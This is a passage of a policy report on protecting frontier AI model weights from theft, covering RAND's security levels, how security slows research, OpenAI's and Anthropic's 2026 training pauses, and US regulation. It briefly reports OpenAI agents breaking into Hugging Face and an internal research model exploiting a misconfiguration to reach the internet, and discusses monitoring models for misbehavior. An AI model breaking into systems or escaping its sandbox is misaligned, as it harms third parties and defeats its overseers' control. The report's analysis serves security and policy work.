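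RAND advises labs to treat the weights as at least ten times smaller than they are. To ensure that stealing the weights would still take 20 years if an attacker compressed them 100-fold, a lab would have to cut its limit to 500 megabytes a month, or about 190 characters of text a second. That is very little for thousands of copies of a model doing research. But text compresses well, so the lab could send more of it within the same limit. It could also keep the model's long reasoning inside the enclave and send out only plans for experiments, which weaker models outside would carry out. RAND's experts argued heatedly about whether such limits work and whether legitimate users could tolerate them.

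The limit barely protects research ideas because they take up so little space. To protect those, the lab has to rely on the outer air gap and on its staff.

### How long would it take?

The SL5 Task Force wants labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 study, proposes a two-to-three-year national program with tens of billions of dollars for secure data centers. He says no existing facility can both make full use of frontier AI systems and defend them against a top state's most serious efforts.

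Labs may need SL5 protection before it is ready. IST's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* says that, on the default path, AI will probably automate AI research before any lab reaches SL5. Thiergart and colleagues note that OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028.

None of these sources estimates how much time AI could save. AI could probably save a lot on the software, where Nevo wants code audits, safer rewrites and more formal verification. But the project can't finish before its slowest part. Suppose the software would take 30 months, the buildings 30 and the new chips 36. If AI cut the software work to six months, the project would still take 36. If it also took nine months off the chips, the project would take 30 because of the buildings. Chip makers have to design in security features before production starts, and vetting hundreds of people takes a lab time. So AI may help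 labs reach SL5 months sooner, but probably not years sooner unless it also speeds up construction and chip manufacturing.

Some experts doubt that SL5 is attainable. Some told RAND that no system could ever seriously hinder the most capable states, while others thought the SL3 measures would stop everyone. Brundage uses the term "security doomers" for people who think such protection is impossible or would slow research too much to be worth it. He calls their view reasonable but disagrees, arguing that weights in particular are worth trying to protect. Calculations about outgoing data support his argument.

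Thiergart and colleagues don't know the answers to some of the doubters' questions: whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help, and whether anyone can secure long-distance links between sites against a state. If either answer is no, a lab could meet every technical requirement in the draft and still lose its weights to a well-placed employee or a tapped cable.

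## How much research speed does stronger security cost, and who can require it?

Many measures that would keep a foreign intelligence agency away from a lab's weights would also slow the lab's researchers. Brianna Rosen, the former White House official who says OpenAI and Anthropic fall short of SL3, thinks better security would require them to isolate systems from outside networks, tighten control of suppliers and restrict what employees can access. Mehta notes that this could slow the development of new models. A lab that accepts the slowdown while its rivals don't may fall behind, which is one argument for a rule that covers all of them.

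### Where the time goes

A researcher on an isolated network can't download a new tool or dataset directly. Someone has to screen each file and bring it across, which might take hours instead of a minute. If only 20 people may handle the weights, everyone else has to wait for one of them whenever an experiment requires handling the weights.

Waiting for approval reduces research output by a larger percentage as research gets faster. Suppose a researcher needs 16 working hours to plan, run and interpret an experiment. Adding a four-hour wait for approval to each experiment means the researcher completes 20% fewer. If AI agents cut the 16 hours to two, the same wait means 67% fewer. A lab can avoid some of this loss by running experiments in parallel or approving a whole series at once, but then each approval involves less scrutiny.

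Stronger security could slow alignment research more than other kinds. Someone who studies a model's internal workings usually needs closer access to the weights than someone who only tests its answers. A lab can reduce the slowdown by giving these researchers priority.

Limits on AI agents can slow research too. In his testimony to Congress, Meserole warned about agents that can read private data, take in untrusted content and communicate with the outside world. For riskier uses, he suggested that no single agent should be able to do all three. But a research agent would benefit from all three. For instance, it might compare the lab's unpublished results with papers on the web and then order computing time from a cloud provider.

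OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that automated monitoring of the company's models takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors, though the share varies a lot between tasks. If a lab used all its chips for monitored work, it could do about 17% less of that work than it could without monitoring. If only half its chips did monitored work, it would lose about 9% overall. The monitoring is mainly meant to detect misbehavior by OpenAI's own models, but it might also detect an intruder using them.

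### OpenAI's two pauses

After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI stopped using frontier models in its research clusters for any run that could execute code or reach the internet through tools. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then reviewed the remaining jobs one by one. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models meant for release. On August 18, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while staff did smaller training runs and tested the safeguards.

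OpenAI wrote that meeting the new security standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". It moved safety and alignment work to the new, more secure environments first, so that work should have lost less time. Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that the company did not answer questions about when the slowdown began, so outsiders can't work out exactly how long it lasted. The slowdown did not delay OpenAI's next major model for long, since GPT-6 Astra came out in September.

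OpenAI paused again that month, after an internal research model used a misconfiguration to get limited internet access. It resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on October 1, with no internet access during frontier training, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. The report does not say whether the large run on hold since August had restarted.

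It is also unclear how quickly OpenAI reacted to the September incident. KSL dates the incident to September 2. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) says the suspension lasted 11 days, which would mean it began around September 20. Either one date is wrong or OpenAI took more than two weeks to suspend training.

On October 22, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research said they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system. A pause of a few weeks evidently gave OpenAI time to deal with the problems it knew about, but not to find all the others.

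### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, from November to January, though no incident forced it to. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that the main purpose of the delay of at least six weeks was to improve the model's alignment and the security guarding its weights. Johnson reports that Amodei may extend the delay if he isn't satisfied with progress by January.

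*Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that improve its models' capabilities to safety-related projects. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research that would make future models more capable. Staff can still use the model for security work during those two weeks. A lab could use that time to search its own systems for flaws.

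Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier labs are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Losing six weeks would erase nearly half of a three-month lead over the nearest rival, or between an eighth and a quarter of the lead over Chinese developers.

### How much progress six weeks costs

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates using its model that the six-week postponement delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The estimated delay is short because Anthropic's other research continues during those six weeks. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay.

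A simple formula shows how six weeks can shrink to a few days. If the postponed model would make research r times as fast, delaying it by D days pushes back later milestones by

D × (1 − 1/r).

A 42-day delay to a model that would speed up research by 6% sets research back 2.4 days. If the model would double research speed, the setback is 21 days. This calculation is much simpler than the AI Futures Project's model, but it shows why the same delay could set research back much more in a year or two, when AI does more of the research.

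*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to study waiting periods like Anthropic's. Its estimates are for the arrival of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), while Lifland's are for two earlier milestones.

| Measure | Delay to fully automated AI research (Lifland) | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
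|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60-day wait for every new model | About 2 months (for a wait of 60 to 90 days) | 3.5 to 5 months (for a wait of 60 to 90 days) | 126 days |

Waiting periods slow research more than a single postponed training run does, because the lab repeats them with each new model. The total delay is still shorter than the sum of the waits, because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, assumes for the sake of argument that six more generations of Claude would be needed. Six waits of 14 days would total 84 days, more than twice Gould and Bostock's estimate.

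Häggström considers the 14-day promise wholly inadequate. He compares Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 kilometers an hour to 85. Lifland wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while the United States tries to negotiate an international slowdown. On the other side, RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, points out that Anthropic is also taking other steps that slow its research, such as moving researchers out of capabilities work. The two-to-three-day estimate covers only the postponed training run.

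Losing only two or three days of overall progress is good news for anyone who wants to prevent theft, because Anthropic gets six weeks to strengthen its defenses. It is disappointing for anyone who wants dangerous AI to arrive later. Nobody can steal the new weights during those six weeks, since they don't exist yet. Six weeks is enough time for software repairs and tighter access rules, but not for the new buildings and chips that SL5 requires. The forecast also leaves out the commercial cost to Anthropic, whose next product may arrive later.

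### Why a lab may spend too little

A lab bears only part of the harm when someone steals its model. Suppose a theft would cost the lab $2 billion in lost business and everyone else $20 billion, for example through cyberattacks. Suppose also that a $100 million security measure would cut the chance of theft from 5% to 3%. The measure would save the lab $40 million on average, less than its price, so the lab has no financial reason to buy it. But it would also save everyone else $400 million on average, so society would be better off if the lab bought it.

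Competition makes this worse. Amodei wrote in September that a "race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives" can increase AI's risks (*We Must Pace the Frontier*). One lab's security spending also protects the public less if a thief can get a similar model elsewhere. If two labs each have a 10% chance of losing a model in a year, there is a 19% chance that at least one does. Halving the risk at one lab lowers this only to 14.5%, and the reduction is smaller if the attacker switches to the weaker lab. Halving it at both brings it below 10%.

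Labs also have incentives to strengthen security. A theft could give a rival a lab's most valuable product and, if it became public, would damage the lab's reputation with customers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also describes a "Race to the Top", in which companies copy one another's responsible practices to attract staff. He asks people who join Anthropic because of a particular practice to say so to the companies they turned down. This competition for staff may work less well for security than for other kinds of safety, because recruits can't see how well a lab protects its weights.

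*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares jumped on news of the six-week delay. This suggests executives may overestimate the financial risk of a short pause. But one day's trading is weak evidence, and investors might react differently if a rival used the time to overtake Anthropic.

### What the law and the accord require

California already regulates weight security to some extent. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, which must describe how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorized transfer or modification. The law sets no minimum level of protection, so a lab that openly aims for SL3 can comply as easily as one that aims for SL5. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, a small sum for a frontier lab.

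SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, but the theft of model weights counts only if it results in death or injury. A lab would probably not have to report that a spy agency had quietly copied its model. A law requiring labs to report every confirmed theft to the government, in confidence if necessary, would give officials a better idea of how often it happens and would hardly slow research.

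The main federal requirements are voluntary. Companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for all AI, with President Trump on September 29, 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

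The companies will therefore hire their auditors a month before the standards are due. The accord's effect on theft depends on whether those standards cover the weights and which attackers they aim to stop. Auditors with inside access could at least settle disputes like the one over Anthropic's SL rating.

### What Congress might add

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares three major proposals from members of Congress. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The last column of this table gives each proposal's effect on theft, inferred from the proposal's main features rather than from specific clauses about weights.

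| Proposal | Main feature | Likely effect on the theft of weights |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Lori Trahan) | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards | Labs would probably still choose their own level of protection |
| MONITOR Act (Adam Schiff) | Government approval before an advanced model's release | Approval may come too late for a model already in internal use |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside labs, and liability for models' unintended actions | Evaluators could spot weak security, but liability may not cover a thief's deliberate misuse |

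A release rule doesn't cover the period before release, when labs already use their strongest models internally. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview for six weeks before any outside organization did. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it passed. Even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would not start until mid-2028, the year OpenAI expects to have automated researchers.

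Amodei's own outline for a law would cover the earlier period by requiring companies to assess security risks each time they start training a frontier model or using one internally. The government could block either step if the risk to the public was unacceptable. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI has echoed his call for guardrails. Anthropic and OpenAI could both gain from rules that smaller competitors would struggle to afford, but a common rule would also remove much of the competitive disadvantage of being careful.

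Amodei also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with AI regulations. Mowshowitz (2026) agrees in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* and adds that liability isn't enough on its own because the incentives are misaligned. After a theft, for example, a victim of a cyberattack would have to show that the attacker used a model stolen from a particular lab and that the lab had been careless.

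### What the government could offer

Mehta reports that Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser who also led intelligence operations at the NSA, thinks the labs could do much more to protect themselves and "should frankly be required to". Rosen wants the government to do more as well, by giving labs classified threat assessments and specialized security expertise. Intelligence agencies may know which supplier a foreign state has broken into or which employees it is trying to recruit, information a lab can't get by running a better model over its own code.

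Meserole, whose organization represents the major labs, told Congress in June that strengthening existing channels for sharing such information would be faster and more effective than building new institutions. He also asked for clear guidance on what companies can tell one another under antitrust and export control law. Such guidance would be easy to provide and could speed up investigations. OpenAI and Hugging Face took nine days to work out that they were investigating the same attack, and labs unsure whether they could legally share information might take longer.

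### The case against mandates

The simplest objection is that delay also reduces any lead over China. If the United States is nine months ahead and a theft would wipe out that lead, a six-week delay would preserve more of the lead than it used up only if it cut the chance of theft by more than 15 percentage points. That is a lot to expect from six weeks of work. But if the delay sets progress back by only two or three days, as the AI Futures Project estimates, a reduction of about one point is enough. The objection is therefore much stronger against rules that permanently slow every experiment than against a single pause. Delay also slows alignment research, unless a rule gives that work priority.

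Critics can also argue that a law would turn security into a checklist. OpenAI had good monitoring before July and could have met a requirement to have it, but it hadn't switched the monitors on for the tests that went wrong. Models also improve faster than legislators revise laws, and RAND's 2024 estimates of what each class of attacker can do already look dated. A rule could instead require labs to hire skilled teams to try to steal the weights and show the results to a regulator. Labs would find it harder to comply with that rule without being secure, but it would cost more and the results would be valuable to a spy.

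Auditors and embedded evaluators are a security risk because they add to the number of people a foreign state could recruit. Amodei wants evaluators to have roughly the same access as employees. Most employees don't need to handle the weights, and evaluators probably don't either, but someone who knows a lab's weakest points could still do a lot of damage.

Giving officials the power to block models also requires trust in their judgment. The June export order on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 cut off defenders along with everyone else and had little lasting benefit. Amodei wants a clear administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland supports the power to block models but thinks disputed judgment calls are unavoidable, because the science of assessing AI risks is still immature. He would rather limit how much computing power companies can use for AI research than make training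 depend on whether a lab's safety and security have kept up.

The drawbacks of closer ties with intelligence agencies may be the hardest to measure. An agency that protects a lab from foreign spies may also want to use the lab's models, and the flaws those models find, in its own operations. A lab that relied on the agency's warnings might find it harder to refuse its requests. Clearance rules like those the NSA is considering for code-breaking research could also exclude many foreign researchers, including people who work on alignment or security. The government could instead pass warnings through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a civilian body that already has voluntary arrangements with many labs, although intelligence agencies might then share less detail.
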